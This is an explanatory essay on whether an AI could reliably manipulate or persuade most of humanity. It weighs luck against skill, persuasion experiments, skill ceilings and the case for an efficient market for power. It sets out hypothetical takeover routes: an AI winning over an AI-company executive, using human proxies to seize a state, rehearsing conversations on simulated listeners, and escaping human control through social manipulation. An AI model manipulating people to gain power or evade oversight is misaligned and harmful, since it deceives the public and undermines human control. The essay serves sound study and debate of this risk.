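# Luck, Skill and Mass Persuasion: Could an AI Reliably Manipulate Most of Humanity?

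## What it means to manipulate a population reliably

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Vladimir Lenin, Adolf Hitler and the founders of the world religions all won mass followings, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether they owed this to skill or luck. One side argues that if a human could talk his way to the head of a great power, a machine much cleverer than any human could do it on purpose. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes this argument from the examples of Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte. It rejects the reply that such people happened to live in times that amplified them, and that nobody can predictably steer toward that kind of power. On this second view, many agitators try, circumstances favour one of them, and later generations mistake the winner's luck for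 a method.

Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by "persuasion", "control" and "luck". Each word has several meanings, and a claim that is clearly true under one meaning can be doubtful under another.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

In the broad sense, persuasion is changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Some writers define persuasion more narrowly, so that it excludes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broad sense suits a question about control better, because someone seeking power needs only to get the population to think or act as they intend, and may use both honest arguments and forged documents to do it.

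Philosophers have found manipulation hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three rough families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves out some cases. A teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone tricks nobody, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. A surgeon who cites a 90 per cent survival rate, when "10 per cent fatality" would put the patient off, says only true things. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture the idea. The working definition above covers trickery and bypassing, and treats plain pressure as a borderline case between manipulation and coercion.

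Coercion changes a person's options: obey, or lose your job, your liberty or your life. Bribery and trade change them too, by adding a reward. All of these usually involve talking, which is why people confuse them with persuasion, but the words only announce the threat or the offer. A rough test is to ask whether the message would still work if everyone knew that the speaker had no money, no police and nothing to sell. (A false promise of payment is a different matter. There the speaker has nothing to give, and the deception does the work.)

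Persuasion is hard to separate from exchange in practice. *levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on how persuasive an AI could become, points out that people often persuade one another by offering something in return. A car salesman can offer a ride in the car and an employer can offer money and status, but intelligence alone supplies none of these. Others in the same debate use "superpersuasion" for anything that gets a person to comply, including blackmail, bribery, hypnosis and drugs. In that sense, a rich enough AI would almost automatically be a superpersuader, since people already do a great deal for money. The interesting claim is narrower and concerns what communication can do without money or force behind it. Historical leaders eventually had both, so anyone who cites them has to work out how much they achieved before they could pay or punish people.

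### Four different achievements

Shifting average opinion is the weakest form of what people call controlling a population. An advertiser or campaigner can do it by moving many people a little or a few people a lot, and no one has to change sides. For example, a public can go from firmly to mildly opposing a tax without any effect on what the government does.

Winning an election is harder in some ways, because there is a fixed date and opponents answer back, but easier in others, because only the margin counts. If two voters in every hundred switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by four points, enough to turn a 51–49 defeat into a 51–49 victory. A small effect can therefore decide a close race, while even a much larger one may not change the result of a lopsided race.

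To command a state, someone must get officials, soldiers and police to carry out orders, including orders that the public dislikes. Persuading most of the public is neither necessary nor enough to do this. *On the concept of political manipulation* distinguishes manipulating individuals from manipulating committees, institutions and states. The distinction matters because a persuader might capture an institution by winning over the few people who direct it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on this route, with an AI picking human proxies and helping them take over a nation. The essay considers this enough power because twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and heavy infrastructure.

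No one has ever controlled most of humanity, and doing so would go well beyond any of the historical examples. On current population figures, the seven most populous countries together hold only slightly more than half of the world's people, so a would-be controller would need India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil all at once. Those countries differ in language, religion and form of government, and several of them are rivals. The historical examples all involve commanding a state or founding a movement, so it takes a further argument to apply them to humanity as a whole.

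The size of a persuader's audience is also different from the strength of its influence on each person. *levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuaders by something closer to strength, from a subhuman persuader through an ordinary human and a "charismatic leader" to a "hypnotic" level, whose effects far exceed those of the most persuasive people in history. The last level is arbitrary control of behaviour, where the right noise makes a listener pick up an axe. The essay places the likely limit in the lower half of the hypnotic level, with an AI about as persuasive as the great leaders but able to work on very many people at once with messages fitted to each. Complete influence over one person achieves little unless that person runs a country, while slight influence over millions of voters may win an election.

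Superhuman persuasion means persuading more effectively than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports that AI systems have already beaten expert humans in experimental conversations about policy and charitable giving. But a system could be superhuman at shifting opinions and donations and still have no dependable way to take over a state.

### What would count as reliable

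Reliable manipulation means bringing a population to an outcome chosen in advance, with high probability and in varied circumstances. A persuader's career can meet one of these three conditions without meeting the others.

The persuader has to set the goal before the result occurs. Otherwise they can go along with events and afterwards claim that the outcome was their plan. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses this test when it observes that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, though it concedes that Bonaparte looks more like an opportunist. The goal must also be specific enough that the persuader could fail to achieve it, unlike "to become important", which is too easy to achieve by accident.

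Success has to be probable as well. A roulette player who bets on 17 and wins chose the outcome in advance but was still only lucky. To distinguish reliable success from luck, we need to know how many attempts were made, including those by people who wrote manifestos and gathered a following but failed. Only the plan as a whole has to be likely to succeed, so a persuader who backs many candidates and needs just one to win could be reliable even if each candidate were unlikely to win.

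Finally, the persuader must be able to repeat the success elsewhere. A politician who holds a safe seat for forty years announces the goal of winning each election and nearly always achieves it, but those wins may be due more to the district than to the politician. Moving the politician to a hostile district or another country would test this, but such moves rarely happen. This test matters most for claims about humanity as a whole, because a method that works in one political culture would have to work in dozens.

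### Two senses of contingency

Those who stress luck appeal to historical contingency, the dependence of an outcome on accidents that could easily have gone otherwise. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) distinguishes two senses of contingency in the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that evolution would turn out differently if it were rewound and run again. In the unpredictability sense, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome depends on the starting point. Whales, for example, have rudimentary pelvises because their ancestors walked on four legs. A marble at the bottom of a bowl lacks this kind of contingency because it would have rolled to the same spot from anywhere inside the rim. Beatty also combines the two senses, so that in a contingent sequence the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so,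 for the outcome but do not guarantee it.

Contingency also comes in degrees. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 2009) treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability, so an outcome is more contingent the more a small change in the initial conditions would alter it. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) illustrates the idea with Archduke Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination in 1914 set off the crisis that led to the First World War. If the war would have broken out even had he lived, the possible histories converge and the killing mattered little, but they diverge if his survival might have averted it. *Historical Necessity* (Northcott, 2026) adds that such judgements belong to our explanations of history and not to history itself, so whether the war was "inevitable" always depends on what one holds fixed.

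A contingent event can sometimes be brought about deliberately. Suppose a town council of nine must vote on a bridge. Four members are for it, four are against, and the ninth will follow the town engineer's advice. The result is contingent in the causal-dependence sense, since different advice would produce a different result. A newspaper reader who knows nothing about the ninth member can only guess the result, but a lobbyist who knows how that member will decide, and who can influence the engineer, can probably get the result she wants. If the ninth member intended to toss a coin, however, no amount of knowledge would help her. And if the vote depended on whether a storm kept one supporter at home, she could know this and still have no way to change the result.

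Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, hold that historical contingency does not require unpredictability and that a contingent outcome can be highly probable. They describe a history with two forks, where the path taken at each had a probability of 0.5, so the final outcome had a probability of 0.25. If the first probability were 0.2 instead, the probability of the outcome would fall to 0.1. If someone could raise both to 0.9, it would rise to 0.81. The outcome would then be likely, even though it would still depend on both forks.

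A persuader can steer history only where outcomes depend on what people say and do, and must know in advance how they depend on it. Where history would reach the same outcome regardless, no persuader can change it. Lenin's and Hitler's success depended on particular accidents, but this does not settle the dispute, because it leaves open whether anyone could have identified those dependencies beforehand and acted on them. Greater intelligence would help only with unpredictability that comes from ignorance, not with the kind that remains however much one knows.

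### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers can't rerun history with a different orator, but they can test a message or a conversation in an experiment. They randomly assign people to two groups and expose only one to the persuasion, using the other as a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so other influences on opinion, such as news and mood, should affect both equally. The average difference between the groups afterwards is the treatment effect.

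Researchers report this difference in several units, which are easy to mix up. Points on a 100-point scale measure how far the average answer moved. Percentage points measure the change in the share of people who do something, such as support a candidate. Standard deviations express the effect relative to how much people's answers already varied, so researchers can compare studies that used different scales.

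In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people rate a proposed tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and their average is 46. Half then discuss the tax with a persuader, while the other half, the control group, discuss something unrelated. Afterwards the control group averages 48, perhaps because of a favourable news story, and the persuaded group averages 58. The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those would have come anyway, so the treatment effect is 10 points. Simon gives about the same average effect for AI conversations in a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain. If the standard deviation of the answers is 25, the effect is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, about 47 per cent of the control group and 63 per cent of the persuaded group are above the midpoint, a difference of 16 percentage points. A headline could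 therefore report the same result as 10 points, 0.4 standard deviations or 16 percentage points.

The size of the groups matters too. With 1,000 people in each, chance alone leaves a margin of error of roughly 2 points either side of the estimated 10. With 50 in each, the margin would be almost 10 points, and researchers could barely tell a strong effect from none.

The effect of persuasion also fades. Suppose the researchers question both groups again a month later and find the control group still at 48 and the persuaded group at 52, so that four of the original ten points remain. A campaigner who held the conversations the day before the vote would have had nearly all ten points, but a ruler who needs obedience for years would have to keep persuading people or find another way to keep them obedient.

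## The case that mass manipulation depends on luck

People doubt that an AI could steer whole populations at will for different reasons, and answering one doubt may not answer the others. Some think nobody has ever shown an extraordinary talent for moving populations, so there is no such talent for an AI to have more of. Others accept that the talent exists but think that having more of it soon stops helping. Still others think that brilliance, persuasive or otherwise, has little to do with who ends up holding power.

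### Nobody has done it twice

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI-safety researcher, comes closest to denying that a talent for mass manipulation exists. He says that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and he knows of no good example of someone who did it repeatedly in different political environments. A second takeover somewhere quite unlike Russia would have shown that Lenin had a general gift for taking over countries. Without one, "the right person at the right time" explains his career just as well. Gietelink Oldenziel sees the same pattern on a smaller scale. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want the hypnotist to succeed. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level of it, the most successful are those who find the right audience and make many attempts.

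Few politicians would take over a second country even if they had a real talent for mass persuasion. One who wins a country has little reason to leave it and start again from nothing elsewhere, and one who rules for life never gets the chance. The lack of second takeovers is therefore weaker evidence for luck than it seems.

One reply in the same discussion cites Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson as evidence of extraordinary political talent. When Johnson became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s, the post carried almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson made it central to how the Senate worked, partly by treating all 203 committee seats as tradable. Three people held the same job within a few years and got very different results, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as politics gets. But Johnson dealt with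 fewer than a hundred colleagues, whose wants he learned one by one, and he gave them committee places, campaign money and votes in return. His career is therefore good evidence of a talent for bargaining, but not of a talent for moving populations.

### The skill ceiling

Even someone with real talent may have little room to improve. The skill ceiling of an activity is the best performance that any amount of ability could reach in it. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling because two careful players always draw, so a supercomputer can do no better against a careful child than another careful child could. Chess has a very high ceiling. One player can consistently beat another who consistently beats a third, and a machine can consistently beat them all. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting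 a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

Gietelink Oldenziel places medicine and law in the middle, and thinks that founding a hugely successful company takes a lot of both skill and luck. He thinks high ceilings are rare and occur mostly in formal systems with clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise. Politics has none of these, and its audiences resist people they think are trying to use them. The nearest activity that anyone has measured is political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that most supposed experts are not much good at it, and that even the best he could find, the "superforecasters", beat others only over limited periods. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar point in an interview with the EFF, a digital-rights group. He does not think most real-world tasks are like chess,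 where programs reached human level and then far surpassed it as hardware and algorithms improved, but he said that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to think they are.

A low limit on what a skill can achieve is easy to confuse with difficulty in practising it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman explain why long tasks are hard for an AI to learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded when they work. If the reward comes only at the end, and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of ever seeing the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10 per cent risk at each step, about 35 per cent of attempts survive ten steps but only 0.5 per cent survive fifty. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, could go back to an earlier position and try a different move,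 but nobody can rerun the 1917 revolution in Petrograd. An AI might therefore fail to master revolution for lack of practice, even if a perfect revolutionary would be unstoppable. Persuasion in a single conversation is easier to practise, because the conversation ends in minutes and the system can try again with someone else.

Much of the argument over the ceiling on persuasion is about whether the target is one person or a whole population. One commenter who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel agreed with him about mass persuasion but disagreed about individuals. The commenter argued that a campaigner who sends everyone the same message can only exploit what large numbers of people have in common, and a few summary facts about the population capture nearly all of that. Once the campaigner knows those facts, extra intelligence doesn't help. A persuader has far more to use against an individual,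 because there is plenty of data online about almost everyone and people's preferences are often inconsistent. For example, someone who prefers a car to a boat, a boat to a caravan and a caravan to a car will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original car and less money. A persuader who spots such inconsistencies can exploit them. The commenter expected significantly superhuman persuasion of individuals to be feasible within about five years.

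If that is right, the limit on what mass messages can do may not protect anyone, because an AI can hold a million separate conversations. Another participant imagines a politician who spends fifteen minutes in private with every voter, volunteering the views that voter already holds. The politician then issues a vague public statement, which each voter interprets in light of the private talk. This could win votes, but it could also backfire if neighbours talk and discover that they were promised opposite things, a risk the politician would avoid by giving everyone the same speech.

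Gietelink Oldenziel conceded a little in these exchanges. Responding to the objection that general intelligence predicts success in nearly every field, even among the most successful, he said that the correlation is not so strong and varies by field. He added that more intelligence still helps where outcomes are hard to predict, but with quickly diminishing returns. The claim that intelligence has limited benefits is easier to defend than the claim that political talent does not exist.

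### Who can be persuaded, and of what

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, thinks the audience limits how far persuasion can go. He can imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology. But he doubts that it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult attracted even people who normally want nothing to do with cults. Even the best cult leaders have not shown that this is possible.

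Suppose that one person in a hundred is open to joining a cult, and that the best human leader recruits half of those people. A perfect leader could at most double the membership, from 0.5 to 1 per cent of the population. To control most of humanity, an AI would also have to make many of the other 99 per cent susceptible, which is a different task from recruiting people who already are.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks that the most extreme case so far is also the limit. This is fair, since nobody has shown that 1 per cent, or any other figure, is a fixed limit. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to "AI psychosis", in which people become deluded through long involvement with a chatbot and sometimes wreck their lives. The essay allows that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and supposes that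 more ordinary people will succumb as models get smarter. The cases prove that some people are susceptible to machines, which Nostalgebraist had already granted, but they don't show whether the susceptible group can grow to include nearly everyone.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on why AI may change society gradually, as electricity did. They argue that some activities have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the activity itself and that no skill can remove. They accept that persuasion is a skill, but think trained humans are already close to that limit, both in persuading people "to act against their own self-interest" and in forecasting geopolitical events. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at either, particularly people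 working in teams with simple automated tools.

Without the condition about self-interest, the experiments on opinions and donations that Clark reports, in which AI systems beat expert humans, would refute the prediction. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind. They discuss an earlier evaluation of language models in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake, and others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so neither test shows much about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

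They acknowledge that their prediction is open to some dispute, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. But limited patience may not be a minor weakness in persuasion. A persuader that never tires or loses its temper, and can return to the subject every day for a year, might do much that a trained human could do in principle but never would in practice.

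People can also lose control of their society without anyone acting against their own interests, and a prediction about self-sacrifice does not cover that case. Imagine an AI adviser that gives honest, profitable advice to every firm in a city. Each firm gains by taking the advice and by sharing more of its accounts. After a few years, the adviser has detailed information about every firm's business and most firms cannot do without it, though few of their owners would have voted for that result. Any one owner who refused would have borne the whole cost of refusing and barely slowed the process.

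### An efficient market for power

According to the efficient-market argument, competition among rivals limits mass manipulation. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* attributes the argument to an unnamed friend, who holds that there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In finance, a market is efficient when prices already reflect what traders know, so no known trick beats it for long. When one trader finds an easy way to make money, others copy it and the profit disappears. On this view, power works similarly because people adapt to new exploits, and even to strange events they can't explain. An attacker can take control of a computer suddenly, whereas a society notices that something is happening and pushes back.

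Suppose a party discovers a style of text message that raises turnout among its supporters, and it may win an election as a result. By the next election, the other parties are sending the same messages, voters have started to delete them unread, and legislators are discussing a ban. The party's strategists may be as skilled as before, but they no longer have an advantage. According to this argument, persuasion can take skill, but the winner depends on luck when there are enough skilled competitors to cancel out each other's efforts.

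Barak and Edelman add that the argument is stronger when the persuader is an AI, because its opponents would have AI tools of their own, unlike a person playing chess against a machine. They could presumably use these tools to spot coordinated messages or write replies. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further, suggesting that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, many more people will compete for power and power will end up more evenly spread.

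According to the essay, though, the market has often failed. Revolutions are common, and human dictators have taken power and kept it until they died. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, but an AI could also keep trying until an opening came, or try to make a stable society unstable, which is the subject of much of Lenin's writing. The analogy with finance is weak here because a trader who beats the market this year has to face the same competitors next year, while a ruler who has seized the police can arrest them. Resistance that would have worn the ruler down over a decade will therefore fail if it starts a month too late.

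Society also needs to notice an exploit before it can adapt. The same essay suggests that an AI might begin with the head of an AI company, whose products reach close to a billion people. Winning over one executive in private gives the public much less to react to than a mass campaign would. But boards, colleagues and competitors all have their own reasons to watch an executive. The efficient-market argument is much weaker against a single quiet success that the winner can then make permanent than against open, repeated persuasion of the public.

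### Plans that run past the horizon

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that skill helps less the further ahead one has to predict. Over a short period, a sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple one. As the period lengthens, uncertainty grows for both, until even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb that someone of modest ability could apply. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation improves forecasts of days to weeks, but beyond that the elaborate models lose their lead. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where large numbers of people, each hard to predict, react to one another over years. They conclude that intelligence has "diminishing returns" in long-range strategy. An AI engineer might easily outclass a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller lead, if any, over a human one.

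They dismiss "three-dimensional chess", their name for strategies too intricate for any human to follow, because such a strategy depends on a long tree of moves and counter-moves, and a surprise at any branch can ruin it. On this account, an AI that wanted in 1902 to rule Russia by 1917 would have been little better than Lenin at predicting the next fifteen years.

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* gives persuasion itself only a few lines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among possible AI superpowers, and the essay says of this one, "we must admit we are skeptical". The reason it gives is that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. This is the weakest passage in the essay. When it was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a person is clearly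 better than another dog at getting a bone from a dog, because a person can distract the dog or trade the bone for something it likes more. Another observed that a rock is even harder to convince than a dog, since a listener needs a certain complexity before arguments can work on it. By that reasoning, humans should be easier to persuade than dogs. The first reader had also attended workshops on how to change people's minds, and thought intelligence plainly helped because participants had to keep several difficult ideas in mind at once. The returns to intelligence might be diminishing, but they did not look negligible.

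Critics also attacked the argument about foresight. One held that chaos makes details unpredictable but leaves long-term trends, such as economic growth, that a planner can use. Barak answered that simple models capture such trends about as well as complex ones do. Another objection seems more damaging. If long plans give an AI no advantage, it will instead make short plans in areas where it does have an advantage, look at the result and plan again. For a persuader, that might mean winning over one official this month and deciding next month whom to approach. Barak and Edelman's argument rules out a master plan for taking over a country, but it doesn't show that a takeover would require one.

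### Cleverness and authority

Few people have tried to measure how much intelligence helps someone gain influence, though this is partly an empirical question. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks* criticizes arguments about AI risk for assuming that control rises steeply with intelligence without estimating how steeply. It suggests comparing the intelligence of successful politicians and media personalities with their height or looks.

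Barak and Edelman's figures for the first half of that comparison come from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which gave cognitive scores for men who later entered various occupations. Members of parliament averaged about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, mayors about 0.6, and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, though the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, around three standard deviations above the mean.

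That inference is too quick. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that intelligence could be a sizeable advantage at every level and leaders would still have unremarkable averages, because selection for charisma, ambition or luck pulls the average down. Suppose the one man in ten thousand with the highest overall electability enters parliament, and electability has a correlation of only 0.18 with cognitive score. If both follow a bell curve, the average member will score about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, as the Swedish members did. Yet a man three standard deviations above the mean will be seven or eight times as likely to get in as a man of average ability. The Swedish figures are therefore consistent with intelligence being a real help and other things mattering much more. They include no one far beyond the human range, so they can't settle what a much greater intelligence could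 do. Barak himself wrote in the discussion that he would not deny that a chief executive or a president can have talent.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

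Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although a country full of people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, and does not expect a single AI to outwit the world.

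This scepticism differs from the others because finding a brilliant persuader would not refute it. Such a persuader might still fail, as Trevithick did. Patel does not rule out an AI that seeks power, and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that training a model to be excellent at coding does not automatically produce them.

People who replied to Patel mostly argued that an AI's situation would differ from a clever human's. One imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a system, which could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and cooperate without the mistrust that divides human allies. Others, discussing trust, pointed out that a candidate who could talk to every voter individually would have a large advantage over one who could not, even with no special gift for persuasion. Another reader objected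 that intelligence can strongly influence who gets power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Patel's account is most convincing for people who inherit an office that already commands obedience. A new president can give orders on the first day without persuading anyone. The account explains less about how people with no office acquire authority. Hitler held no public office when he began to fill beer halls in Munich, and the people who came to listen had no obligation to believe him.

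## The case that mass manipulation is a skill AI could master

The case that AI could master mass manipulation also starts from Hitler's early audiences. When Nostalgebraist doubted that an AI could become a "super-Hubbard", Scott Alexander replied that L. Ron Hubbard may only be as successful as a leader can get before people stop calling him a cult leader and start calling him something else, such as a dictator or prophet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reprinted the exchange in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* in November 2024 and added his own argument about what a machine could do that Hubbard could not.

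### The level above the record

Alexander puts Hitler one level above Hubbard. He says Hitler was neither rich nor especially clever, but joined a party of 55 members and was dictator of a great power about ten years later. He also says some people who hated Hitler went to a speech out of curiosity and came away as followers. How far speeches explain Hitler's rise is a question for historians. Alexander puts Muhammad a level higher, but says he is not calling him manipulative, only a genius at creating movements. In his account, Muhammad was a merchant who converted his family and friends, had to leave his city, converted another and came back with an army. Alexander leaves the level above Muhammad empty and thinks it is the one to worry about.

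The ranking weakens the argument that only a small minority could fall for a cult. That limit may hold for cults, but not for a movement that looks to its recruits like ordinary patriotism or religion. Millions of Germans who would never have joined a cult, for example, voted for Hitler.

However, the levels measure how much each leader's movement came to control, which is a poor guide to how persuasive the leader was. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that religions grow mostly through births, conquest and adoption by existing societies, because adults are hard to convert. Fourteen centuries of parents, teachers and rulers helped make Islam as large as it is. So Muhammad's place above Hitler doesn't show that he had more effect on each listener, and a leader might reach the empty level through more time and bigger armies rather than more skill.

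Alexander supports his point about the burden of proof with an analogy. Socrates might have thought that nothing gets colder than about 40°F (4°C), because Athens rarely did. The real limit is about 277 degrees Celsius lower, and physicists found it through theory and careful experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, similarly argued in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that the best physicist in ancient Greece could hardly have imagined a talent like Newton's.

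We can't tell from a record alone how far it could be beaten. Light is the fastest thing anyone has observed, and physicists know from their theory of motion that nothing can go faster, but nobody has a comparable theory of persuasion. Physics also improved because each generation kept what the last had discovered. Rhetoric has changed much less, and teachers still recommend Aristotle's *Rhetoric* for its advice, while they teach his physics as history. Perhaps the Greeks were already close to the limit of what persuasion can do, or perhaps speakers could never measure which of their methods worked. If the problem was measurement, controlled experiments might now let persuasion improve as physics did.

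In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Alexander argues that persuasion differs from proving theorems "but it's still a skill", and suggests Hitler as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. That bound is reasonable if the AI has everything Hitler had, including a human body, a war record and an electorate in the middle of a depression. It does not apply in a prosperous country whose people have just read about the danger.

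### What a machine could add

Mowshowitz begins with a machine that imitates the best human persuaders, whose existence proves their level is possible. He then adds unlimited time to think, vast knowledge, accurate reading of every reaction, freedom from emotional mistakes, and practice on simulated people. He considers it absurd to think that a machine with all these advantages would persuade no better than a human. But he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how advanced an AI would have to be.

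*The Three AI Pills* (2026) argues that sceptics confuse the claim that persuasion has an upper limit with the claim that humans are already near it. The first claim is almost certainly true, but it doesn't support the second. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this confusion by making the second claim explicitly, but they need evidence for it.

Rehearsal is the most ambitious item on Mowshowitz's list. He has in mind Monte Carlo tree search, which helped programs master the board game Go. Before each move, the program explores many continuations and picks the move that tends to lead to the best results. A persuader could choose sentences the same way, using a simulated listener to supply the replies. With five sensible things to say at each of eight turns, there are 390,625 ways to conduct the conversation, and a fast machine could try many of them before speaking.

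A Go program works from the exact rules of the game, but a simulated listener is only a guess about a real one. If the simulation predicts each reply correctly nine times in ten, it will predict all eight replies in a conversation correctly only 43 per cent of the time. The persuader can reduce this problem by searching again after each real reply. It is harder to deal with tactics that work on the simulated listener but would work on no real person, because the search will find them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) notes that earlier tests found language models strong at writing persuasive text but weak at simulating how persuasion unfolds.

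Speed and knowledge have better experimental support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were more persuasive than world-championship debaters and other experts, even when the experts chose the issue, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The researchers traced the advantage to the amount of information the AI could produce quickly. When they held the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it. So AI can already be more persuasive than the best humans, at least in text. But the tie suggests that these systems do more of what good human persuaders do, rather than persuading in a fundamentally different way.

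Sceptics also say that persuasion depends on context, such as who is speaking and where. Mowshowitz replies that an AI could arrange the context, or give a human an earpiece and tell them what to say. He discusses whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years, for under $50 billion, with existing construction methods. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, answered no. Mowshowitz answered yes, but thought the AI would have to take over at least the government of California in the process. The two could agree that no speech would get the railway through California's planning laws and budget process, but they would still disagree about whether an AI could use persuasion to gain control of the people who run that process.

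Bostrom set a much higher standard for "social manipulation" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it is one of six superpowers he thought an AI might use to take control of the world. It would help the AI win support and escape human control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The AI would have to outdo every party, church, advertiser and government together, including any AI tools they used, which is far harder than beating a champion debater. An "efficient market for power" would do little to stop such an AI, but defining the ability doesn't show that anything could have it.

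Bostrom suggests that an AI could acquire abilities it lacks. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills. He also argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such power. An AI might therefore have no more control over what we do than an elephant, with its much bigger brain, has over what a mouse does.

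### Whether evolution got there first

Machines may have a harder time surpassing humans at persuasion than at mathematics. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that skill at persuading others has long affected how many children people have, so evolution has selected for it much more strongly than for skill at algebra. Humans might therefore be close to the limit in persuasion but easy to overtake in mathematics, and the commenter guessed that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion.

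Evolution would also have favoured listeners who were hard to exploit, which strengthens the objection. But the abilities to persuade and to resist persuasion both evolved in small groups of people who met face to face and could remember who had cheated them. Our distant ancestors never had to resist a speaker that was available at all hours and had read everything its listener had written.

Animals can also respond more strongly to something artificial than to the thing their response evolved for. Herring-gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. No gull has a bill like that, so chicks had never needed to evolve a way to ignore it. The example shows that a response can still be exploitable after long evolution, although human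 judgement is far more flexible than a chick's pecking, and people can warn one another about a trick.

The commenter also had doubts, because language models could already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court. Another reader thought writing such arguments was very different from whatever Charles Manson did to build his murderous "family". The experiments with debaters have since shown that AI can be more persuasive than experts in text, so a limited kind of superhuman persuasion came soon, but they don't show that a machine could do what Manson did.

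Readers of *The Three AI Pills* disagreed about whether AI is still becoming more persuasive. One argued that progress had stalled since late 2024 because developers have no easy way to measure how persuasive an answer is, so they cannot train models to improve. This reader cited a study in which two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did much worse than the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Another reader replied that the long-term trend was still clearly upward, like that of a stock market that has bad years.

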